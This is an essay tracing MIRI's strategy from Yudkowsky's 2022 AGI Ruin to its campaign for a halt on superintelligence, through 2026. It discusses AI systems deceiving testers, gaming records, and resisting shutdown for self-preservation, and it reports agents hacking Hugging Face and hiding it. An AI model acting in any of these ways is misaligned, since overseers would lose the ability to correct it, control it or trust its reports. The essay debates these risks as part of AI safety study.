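MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022, makes 43 points about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. He set a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also said he no longer cared what method achieved this.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible, and he expected ordinary science to solve it given a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He also thought that if people had a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work would turn out to be simple.

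His example of a simple method is max(x, 0), a function used in neural networks. Each layer of a network applies a function to its inputs, and for decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Gradient descent works backwards through the layers, and at each one it multiplies its correction by the slope of this function. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers the slopes alone shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size. The slope of max(x, 0) is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the correction. This function is also simpler than the sigmoid, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it.

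Yudkowsky thought that people would be building AGI with the equivalent of sigmoids. This is close to the 2018 argument that researchers were missing concepts that would seem clear once found, but his estimate of whether anyone would find them in time had changed.

He called one part of his case the "first critical try". He argued that at some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong aims could kill everyone. Developers can watch weaker systems fail and correct them, but the first system above that level has to be aligned already, because nobody would survive to fix the mistake. Developers must therefore rely on training done in safe conditions to keep the system aligned once its mistakes could be deadly.

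Yudkowsky argued that this trust would be misplaced. A more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, so some problems will appear only when it is too late, and others will return after developers think they have fixed them. A system may also behave well to deceive the people testing it. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guessed that this problem would appear about halfway through the sequence. If there were twenty problems, about ten would first appear after systems had begun to hide their aims. Researchers could try to produce those ten early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict what the problems were and find solutions that still worked in the dangerous system.

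Yudkowsky argued that developers could not avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, because they face a time limit. Computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if the careful ones held back, a careless one would eventually go ahead. The leader would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", meaning something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He used the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, to show roughly how much power this would take, though he did not advocate doing it. Any system that powerful would be dangerous, so the leader would still face the critical try.

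Yudkowsky wrote that facing a deadline or having only one attempt would be a terrible challenge on its own. Developers with a deadline but unlimited safe attempts could at least fail quickly and learn. If they had only one attempt but no deadline, they could wait until they understood what they were doing.

Slow research is a serious problem when AGI is close and there is only one chance to align it. Suppose a good theory of alignment is thirty years away and AGI is ten years away. In most fields, engineers could go ahead without the theory and learn from accidents, as the builders of steam engines did. They cannot do that if the first accident kills everyone. Cutting the research to twenty-five years hardly helps, because the theory would still come fifteen years too late. An organisation in this position has to find a much faster approach or get more time.

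Yudkowsky did not expect to get more time. He wrote in 2022 that restraint by all the powerful developers would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He mentioned this exception in passing, but from 2023 MIRI campaigned for something close to it.

Some of Yudkowsky's pessimism came from MIRI's own failures. In *AGI Ruin*, he reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve even a simple goal like fetching coffee once it has been shut down. He compared making an exception for shutdown to teaching a system that is good at arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 is 555. Training might achieve this on familiar problems, but he expected the exception to break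 down on new ones because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned.

He also thought that the safety field could not recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would mostly fund work that made none. This criticism also applies to MIRI, because its research was mostly private and outsiders had no good way to recognise progress in it.

### Christiano on learning from experiments

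Christiano replied the same month. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, but had left and was working at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought that AI systems might permanently take control from people, perhaps abruptly, and that no existing plan for alignment was likely to work without major revision. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He complained that Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims.

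The complaint is a little unfair to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. He argued that this information may not carry over to stronger ones. But he wrote much more about the limits of experiments than about what people could learn from them.

Christiano argued that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, unmet standards for understanding the inside of a network, and unanswered theoretical questions. They could work on all of these by trial and error. He worried that nothing would force developers to do this work, because they could build valuable products without solving alignment. He concluded that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but does not make the science so much harder.

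He also answered the argument about deception. He wrote that researchers can study deceptive systems in advance. If they fail to solve deception, everyone dies and the later problems don't matter, but if they succeed, they can study those problems next. In the example with twenty problems, solving the tenth would let researchers see the other ten.

This works if the problems appear one at a time. Yudkowsky expected many of them to appear almost together after a sharp gain in ability. Christiano expected developers to keep training their systems as they gradually became more capable, with no great leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones. He also thought that AI would greatly speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. So they were again disagreeing about the pace of takeoff, which they had failed to settle in 2021.

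One reader suggested a position between theirs. Even if developers learned everything they could from experiments, they might prevent only the embarrassing failures. Rarer failures could still occur once systems were dangerous, and the outcome would depend on how long people had to live with that risk before AI could help remove it.

Christiano thought that MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore did not see its failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown as much evidence that the problem was unsolvable, and he thought people mostly did not know how hard alignment was.

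This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about alignment from what one small organisation could not do. It also counts against the fit claim, because it suggests that MIRI was poorly equipped for the work. But it gave MIRI no reason to carry on, because MIRI should have looked for another plan whether the problems were too hard for anyone or only for MIRI.

### Soares on the hard part

Soares argued against relying on experiments in two posts that summer. In June he described a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to work in a very wide range of new situations, but the training that kept its aims in line does not carry over nearly as well. In July, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* went through current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem. He also discussed some that he found promising.

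Both men expected abilities to spread to new situations more reliably than good aims, for the kind of reason Yudkowsky had given in *AGI Ruin*. Consider a system that manages the stock in a warehouse. If it has a false belief about where the boxes are, it will make mistakes, and training will correct the belief. Now suppose the system wants the records to look accurate and does not care whether they are. As long as it cannot tamper with them, it will get the same scores as a system that wants them to be accurate, so training has nothing to correct. The difference appears only when the system becomes capable enough to falsify the records.

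If they were right, an alignment method that worked on every system before the turn could still fail after it. Yudkowsky supported this with the comparison to evolution. He pointed out that people invented contraception only late, when their abilities were growing very fast.

Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If breeders selected people for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thought, they would quite likely get those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He found it plausible that even careful breeding would fail at a level far beyond present human abilities. Soares could still be right, then, since his worry was about systems that go far beyond people. But Christiano thought any such failure would come much later, when developers would have far better tools and AI systems to help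 them.

Soares was less gloomy than Yudkowsky about the technical problem itself. In the June post he called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult in purely technical terms. A big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the central challenges, such as how to aim optimization. He had used nearly the same words in 2018 to describe what people were confused about. He still thought this was the right subject four years after MIRI had committed to it and about eighteen months after he had announced that MIRI's main effort had failed.

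### What MIRI had decided by the end of 2022

Later in 2022, someone asked Bensinger what MIRI's current plan was, and he answered that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky were explaining their views to others and watching for hopeful ideas.

He described two thresholds. If an idea had even "a tiny scrap of hope" and needed money, MIRI would make sure it got funding, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offered significant hope, MIRI would put everything it had into it, as it had done with the 2017 programme. Several ideas passed the lower threshold, possibly including parts of that programme, but none passed the higher one.

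MIRI therefore kept hosting research that its leaders did not expect to succeed. Staff chose their own directions without needing approval from Soares or Yudkowsky. Garrabrant, Demski and others continued to work on problems related to embedded agency, which Garrabrant saw more as a cluster of connected confusions than as an agenda.

As Bensinger understood it, MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in this work because they thought it was producing results too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI. On this account, they no longer believed that any line of research they knew of would produce results in time. They had not decided that deconfusion was unnecessary, and they had found nothing to replace it.

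Researchers working on foundations disagreed about the timing. One who was developing the infra-Bayesian approach, which MIRI had praised in 2020, still expected success to come from understanding alignment before anyone knew how to build AGI. This researcher told Bensinger and Yudkowsky that working out what people want was tricky but probably tractable.

MIRI had also changed its mind about who should do the research. In 2018 it had trusted small groups to do it and left field-building to others. Now Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever one worked best. He personally thought that trying to solve alignment was still the most useful thing the world could do, even if Soares and Yudkowsky were not the best people to do it. MIRI was looking for people with original ideas and for executives who could run their own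 projects. It no longer had much need for the kind of engineers it had eagerly recruited before 2020, and Bensinger suggested that they apply to Redwood Research.

In April 2022 he had said that MIRI was overdue for a post explaining its strategy, but it did not publish one until 2024. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022 and, according to MIRI (2024), resumed in April 2024. At the end of 2022, MIRI had not yet turned to policy. Bourgon recalled that until 2023, despite the lack of technical progress, MIRI had much more hope in some solution that relied on aligned AI, because an international agreement seemed so obviously difficult to reach and enforce.

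## The turn to policy and the end of the Agent Foundations team, 2023 to 2024

During 2023, MIRI's leaders came to see governments as a better hope than alignment research. Bourgon gave two reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024). MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its first attempts to address the public had gone better than it expected. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

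### What changed MIRI's mind

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made them more pessimistic about research. These staff already thought that AGI might be close. They now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

This supported one step of the 2018 argument, Soares's claim that people could reach AGI without better concepts. It also made the timing claim harder to defend. Developers who need no further discoveries can advance as fast as they can get chips and data, while researchers trying to understand optimization still have to wait for insights.

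The public's response gave MIRI more reason for hope. In February 2023, Yudkowsky talked about the danger on the podcast Bankless. In March, *TIME* magazine published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, enforced by governments under an international agreement. The article was the most-viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Harlan Stewart, who joined MIRI's communications team the following year, reported that it also prompted concerned questions at a White House press briefing. Bourgon wrote that the reactions of the public and policymakers had been "pretty reasonable".

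Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, began to warn publicly about AI, which Bourgon considered pivotal. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

At the end of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, and three other senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on AI "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the beginning of the year.

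This is good evidence that people would listen to MIRI, but weaker evidence that governments would do what it wanted. The one-sentence statement contains no call for a halt, and three of its signatories were running companies that MIRI wanted governments to restrain. The Senate forum took place after MIRI had announced its change of strategy in October, so it could not have caused the change. Bourgon did not count on quick success. He thought that even if policymakers rejected a halt at first, MIRI could help set precedents and lay the groundwork for one, in case a serious AI disaster later changed their minds.

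MIRI was surprised partly because it had spoken mostly to technical people. In a discussion of the October announcement, a member of MIRI's staff explained that they were used to their arguments failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had wrongly expected the same from everyone else. The prevailing view at MIRI had also long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and make them build it faster. The staff member now thought that ordinary people who had tried GPT-4 no longer saw AGI as science fiction, and that it was "time to freak them out."

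### New leaders and new priorities

MIRI announced Bourgon's appointment as chief executive in October 2023, four months after it became official. Soares said the change largely recognized how MIRI already worked, since Bourgon had run its daily business for many years. He also said that morale had been low and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Widespread attention to AI had since opened new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to pursue them.

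MIRI also hired a manager for each of its two main areas of work. Lisa Thiergart, who had worked in machine-learning labs and startups, took over research. Gretta Duleba, who had led large engineering teams at Google before becoming a relationship counsellor, took over communications.

MIRI had once put most of its effort into one programme, but its three leaders, Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon, disagreed about which technical research was most promising. The board therefore gave each of them a separate budget to fund research, in addition to what the organisation funded as a whole.

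In January 2024, Bourgon listed MIRI's objectives in this order:

1. **Policy.** Make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users.
2. **Communications.** Explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, especially where this could make it more normal to discuss.
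3. **Research.** Continue to fund a range of projects, including alignment research and work that supports the other two objectives.

Bourgon saw communications mainly as a means to policy, and he expected both to rank above research. MIRI had quickly changed how it presented itself. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to the senators, dated 29 November, still described MIRI as an organisation that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

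He also gave figures for how soon MIRI expected AGI, which Soares had not done in 2018. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers. Their median forecast was 9 years and their mean was 14.6. Most expected AGI in less than ten years, though one person answered 52.

The median is the better guide to what the group thought, because a single high answer can pull up the mean of a small group. If ten people had answered, leaving out the answer of 52 years would lower the mean from 14.6 to about 10.4 years. The respondents all worked for an organisation that already believed AGI could come soon, so the poll does not show that AGI was nine years away. It does help explain what MIRI did. Soares had argued that some insights have to wait for others, and a group that expects AGI in about nine years cannot count on finishing a long series of them.

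### The beliefs behind the reversal

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research, "and not in outreach work." By December 2024, MIRI (2024) described itself as "well positioned" to bring its ideas to policymakers and the public.

The turn to policy could make sense even if MIRI had not become worse at research. An organisation's comparative advantage is whatever it can most usefully do given what everyone else is doing, so it depends on how much each kind of work is worth as well as on skill. For example, an excellent bridge designer in a town that will flood next week might do more good by filling sandbags than by designing bridges.

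MIRI had come to expect less from research. In 2018, Soares had thought it "very possible" that MIRI would finish its research in time, but in 2024 Bourgon thought it very unlikely that the whole field, including MIRI, could make progress fast enough to prevent extinction.

MIRI's view of outreach had also changed. Soares had thought that others were already doing plenty of it. Duleba saw a gap, because she believed that the many organisations talking to policymakers diluted their message in public, even though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. The two views are compatible, because Soares was thinking mainly of efforts to interest machine-learning researchers in safety, while Duleba wanted to reach politicians and the public.

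MIRI also changed its view of how the period of danger would end. In 2017 it had hoped that a careful developer would end it with a minimal aligned AGI. Someone replying to readers for MIRI after the January update wrote that this would still be the priority if AI were easy to use safely for concrete tasks. But the respondent thought that people were very unlikely to be able to control the first superintelligent systems, and that governments would therefore have to stop anyone from building them. The respondent would have been much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

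A simple model shows how these beliefs lead from research to policy. Let h be the probability of a halt, a the probability that alignment research succeeds without one, and b the probability that it succeeds with one. The overall chance of success is then

h·b + (1 − h)·a.

Suppose a halt has a 2% chance of happening, and the chance of success is 50% with a halt and 1% without one. The overall chance of success is then about 2%. A campaign that raises the chance of a halt to 4% increases the overall chance of success to about 3%. To match that gain, researchers would have to double the chance of success without a halt to 2%, or raise the chance of success with one from 50% to 99%. Now suppose the chance of success without a halt is 20%, which is closer to the hopes of 2018. The same campaign would add only 0.6 percentage points, and researchers could match it by raising that 20% to about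 20.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an organisation can move from research to campaigning simply because it has lost hope of success without a halt.

MIRI kept the necessity claim. It wanted a halt to last until people understood the relevant phenomena far better, which assumes that nobody could safely go ahead without that understanding. In the April 2024 newsletter, Stewart also highlighted a report in which MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen argued that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI would lead to misalignment and catastrophe by default. MIRI had used this kind of reasoning in 2018 to argue for doing the research quickly, and now used it to argue for stopping AI development.

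Soares and Yudkowsky had moved furthest from the fit claim. According to a note in the January update, both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their current mental abilities. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by "uploading" (copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail for it to think there), so that smarter people could then work out alignment.

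Soares argued for this on practical grounds. After a halt, regulators might find it very hard to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI. He thought enhancement was far less risky and that its success would be much easier to judge. But relying on enhancement made the old research harder to justify even if MIRI secured a halt, because he and Yudkowsky no longer expected ordinary researchers to be the ones who used the extra time. Bourgon noted that others at MIRI had different levels of hope.

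### Asking for a shutdown

In May 2024, Duleba set out MIRI's communications strategy, whose aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier (most capable) AI systems worldwide.

Duleba expected the usual political process to produce laws that were too weak, because lawmakers form coalitions by trading concessions and she feared they would water down any serious measure. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

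Since no such laws were in sight, she also made a smaller request, that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch", the means to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. They would need international controls on the computing power used for training, and procedures for acting quickly. A government could agree to this without yet accepting that a shutdown was necessary.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, but Duleba did not think MIRI could persuade them on its own. Some would not be able to judge the arguments themselves, so MIRI also had to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience who were used to thinking carefully about risk. Elected politicians want to please voters, so she also wanted the public to demand regulation. She still valued debate with technical experts, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments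 to a high standard.

She rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and save MIRI's credibility for proposals that politicians might accept. Other groups were already taking that approach, she thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and she did not believe a mild message could produce such a drastic policy. She accepted that, in the short term, some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings.

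That reasoning is sound if only a complete shutdown would be enough. If a partial measure could substantially reduce the danger, a blunt campaign might deprive MIRI of the influence it needed to obtain one. Duleba's case for bluntness therefore depends on MIRI's view of how hard alignment is and on her judgement of politics.

MIRI also had to decide how much of its technical pessimism to share with policymakers. The staff member who answered readers in January pointed out that policymakers cannot easily check whether alignment is generations away. They can more easily confirm that nobody has solved it, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. These weaker claims are enough to justify preparing for a halt, and they do not require them to judge between rival theories of optimization.

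MIRI planned to begin with material that would stay useful for years, including a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. It would use interviews and social media to draw people to it. Duleba ruled out organising protests and, for the time being, building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because neither suited MIRI's strengths and other groups were already working on both. She supported those groups' demonstrations of intermediate abilities, but thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most. She also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, because MIRI already wanted more of his time and energy than he could give.

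The team had little experience with this kind of work. At the start of 2024 it consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done the job largely alone since 2014, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. It had hired three more people by the end of April. That spring, Duleba concluded that MIRI could not finish its material partly because its staff disagreed about how to persuade people. The senior staff knew many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers knew how to teach difficult ideas to people without a technical background. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

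Duleba had already acknowledged one mistake in the *TIME* article, which she had helped to edit before joining MIRI. Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He meant that states would have to enforce an agreement even against those who defied it, but the phrase was easy to mock and misread. Duleba said MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it, and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had.

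### Thiergart's dissent

Thiergart disagreed with the order of the new priorities, and Bourgon published her objection as a note to the January update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she considered research its "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more people for empirical work.

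In her dissent, Thiergart argued for research that would support regulation, such as work on safety standards, and not for the deconfusion-first strategy. For example, before regulators could forbid companies to release systems above some level of danger, somebody would have to find a scientifically sound way to measure that danger. She considered this a priority for at least the next one or two years, and wanted organisations outside the AI companies to help with it. She suggested that MIRI could also draw on its experience in Agent Foundations to produce theoretical frameworks.

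She thought MIRI was addressing the wrong people with the wrong arguments. She wanted it to present technical arguments, ideally with experimental support, to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments to the public. She expected little from regulation within one to three years, and more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers that the risks were real.

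In the model of halts and research, Thiergart's point is that good research can raise h. A minister who hears alarming claims from MIRI may ask a scientific adviser whether they are true, and the adviser will want to see evidence. If MIRI has no evidence that the adviser respects, a popular campaign may fail there.

The leadership explained its reasoning in the January update and the communications strategy. Bourgon thought AGI could be only a few years away, which would leave little time for research to produce useful results. Duleba doubted that MIRI could convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to. She hoped instead to reach advisers who could judge risks for themselves. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that if the leading developers held back, others would soon catch up. On that view, a company that followed Thiergart's advice would gain a little time,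 but only governments could stop its competitors.

The success of Yudkowsky's article supports the leaders, because it brought MIRI's views to more people in a week than its technical papers were ever likely to reach. But some of their own admissions support Thiergart. In 2018, Soares wrote that he and other senior staff had "never been particularly good" at explaining what they were doing and why. In the discussion of the October announcement, someone from MIRI who was in touch with policy groups said it was unclear whether direct talks with policymakers should be an important part of MIRI's work, because they were far outside its expertise. MIRI's status as a tax-exempt charity also limited how much of its budget, including salaries, it could spend on policy work, so it relied partly on allies such as the Center for AI Policy.

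MIRI gave Thiergart part of what she wanted. By April 2024 it was setting up a technical governance team, with her and Barnett as the first members, and hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. The team would study the technical side of regulation, look for weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies, and advise policymakers. By June, it had sent comments to the US standards agency NIST on its draft guidance on AI risk, and to four senators on their proposed framework.

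This compromise did nothing for theoretical research on agency. MIRI's leaders and Thiergart disagreed about whether campaigning or research should come first, but both wanted most of MIRI's new work to help governments control AI.

### The Agent Foundations team leaves

The January update gave little indication that the Agent Foundations team might close. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and would expand the research team, partly to communicate its results better. But according to Demski, the process that led to the team's closure took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

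MIRI first ended another project, announcing in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was shutting down the Visible Thoughts Project, its attempt to train language models to write out their reasoning. It had considered the idea relatively promising, though still a long shot.

On 14 June, MIRI announced in *MIRI updates* that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this type of work would yield significant results in time. They had turned to other priorities, and the team lost its two most important supporters inside MIRI. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of humanity's most crucial problems.

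Senior leaders had considered at least two ways of keeping a connection with the team. One was to give it a new focus, which MIRI did not specify, although Thiergart had proposed using the team's experience to develop theory for regulators. The other was to make the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives donations for a project and handles its administration so that the project does not have to found its own charity. Donors would have given money that MIRI could spend only on Agent Foundations. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

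MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense" in the end. A reader asked why MIRI would not even sponsor the kind of research that a halt was supposed to make time for. Bensinger replied that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he still thought the world was better off with the team than without it. He added that MIRI continued to sponsor some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including work that would be useful only after a halt.

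That explains why the leaders did not want to pay for the work, but it is a weaker reason for refusing fiscal sponsorship, since other people's donations would have covered the cost. Sponsorship would still have taken some of MIRI's attention, and donors or politicians might have found it odd for an organisation campaigning for a shutdown to host a group studying how AI could reason. MIRI did not give either reason.

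One supporter wrote an open letter against the team's separation from MIRI, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems could one day help with it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided not to publish the letter and came to see advantages in the separation. An independent group could raise its own money, choose its own problems and avoid working in an organisation that had little hope for it. But the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda, and the supporter was still trying to find them a fiscal sponsor.

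Lack of money does not seem to have forced MIRI to close the team. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Earlier in 2024 it had expected a somewhat smaller reserve, but its investments did well and it spent less than forecast. It was also hiring for its other teams. MIRI could probably have afforded to keep a handful of theorists if its leaders had believed the theorists' work would matter in time.

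Demski was blunter than MIRI about the decision, writing in August that it had "eliminated" the team. He had not yet found funding, so he invited readers to support him through Patreon. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that he should continue roughly the same research.

Demski intended to concentrate on tiling agents, the old question of how a system can trust a successor that may be more intelligent than itself. For example, he wanted to know under what conditions an AI system that refuses to deceive its users would make sure, when rewriting its own program, that the new version also refuses. The system cannot check every decision a smarter version might make, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the new version's goals. He hoped that similar results would show people when they could justifiably trust an AI system.

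Demski also left feeling burned out on highly secretive research. He believed, "contrary to some views at MIRI", that secrecy significantly slowed research because researchers got less feedback. In 2018 MIRI had expected secrecy to make its research faster.

He had also struggled to see how secret results would help anyone. He wrote that there was always the idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. MIRI's 2017 plan had been to pass its ideas to a suitable AGI project, but it had not found one. By 2024 it was asking governments to make sure that nobody built AGI.

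Demski still believed that the bottleneck in AI safety was confusion about concepts such as human values. He planned to keep working on it, but to publish more and hold many of his research discussions in public.

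## MIRI and its former researchers since mid-2024

MIRI and its theorists parted in June 2024, but they still agreed that nobody understands AI well enough to make a superintelligent system safe. MIRI tried to persuade governments to stop anyone from building one. Two of the theorists, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, kept trying to develop that understanding and now worked in public.

### Missing understanding as a reason to stop

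In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) repeated this claim to donors that winter. By superintelligence, MIRI means AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science, business and war.

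The words about present understanding carry over the old argument for deconfusion. One chapter is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are building software they do not understand, by a process closer to alchemy than to science. Alchemists had recipes that worked for making strong acids, but without a theory of the elements they could not know that none of their recipes would ever turn lead into gold. AI developers likewise know which training recipes produce capable systems, but mostly cannot explain how the finished systems work. MIRI describes such AI as "grown, not crafted".

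MIRI sets out the same case step by step in *The Problem*. It argues that AI will not stop improving at human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. It says that such a superintelligence would be lethal, but that governments can still prevent anyone from building one. As evidence for the first step, MIRI cites Go, where AI went from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to one within a year. MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if this were still two decades away.

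The case for a halt is easier to make than the one Soares made in 2018. He had to persuade people both that understanding was missing and that MIRI's research could provide it, while a campaign for a halt only has to persuade them of the first. In December 2024, MIRI described the basic case for its new strategy as much simpler and less technical than before.

But ignorance alone does not justify a halt, because engineers can often learn from their mistakes, as the builders of steam engines did. MIRI's argument still depends on Yudkowsky's view that nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

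### Drafting a halt

MIRI's technical governance team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI and what an international halt would look like. These questions are connected because a government is unlikely to stop its own developers unless it can check that other countries have stopped theirs, and large collections of specialised chips are easier to find than research ideas.

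The team published an annotated draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out, and later a report with a draft international agreement. MIRI then wanted to turn this work into packages that a sympathetic politician could use immediately. It reported that people in government and at think tanks had found the team's papers useful, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI made these claims while it was raising money, though it also said that the world was still a long way from a coordinated response.

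In 2026, MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and wrote short memos for policymakers. One memo in *MIRI updates* collects statements since 2017 in which the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures said they were willing to coordinate on AI. These statements are evidence against the view that China would never agree to a halt, though governments often say they are willing to negotiate and then reject the terms.

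Events gave the campaign more publicity than the memos did. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, described two of them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide it. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares had suggested organising colleagues instead of quitting. Soares later said he was very glad Coxon had ignored the advice. He also said the hacking gave him hope, because it had demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

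Soares, MIRI's president, still thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. He also said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. The same subject had caused trouble for Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, and Duleba had regretted the article's wording, but Soares evidently still thought the point worth making bluntly.

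*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI. Neither had become law by early December. Even if both passed, they would fall short of MIRI's aim, because a halt must also bind other countries.

### Paying for the campaign

MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with the $5.6 million it had projected for 2024. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, $6 million less than it wanted, so it held its first fundraiser in six years that December.

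MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, or 57% of its $6 million target, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors contributed $1.8 million, a third of it on the last day of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI had not known whether people who had funded its mathematical work would also fund its campaigning. Returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, though 195 of the donors were new.

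In early 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. Together with the expected reserve and the fundraiser, these gifts come to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the $8 million MIRI had provisionally budgeted for 2026.

In its 2026 budget, MIRI set aside about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance, though MIRI said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment work by its own staff.

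### Where the theorists went

The theorists have much less funding, some of it from the same source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that a panel of evaluators recommended to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The recommended grants include about $1.6 million for MIRI, nearly all of it to match other donations, and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program.

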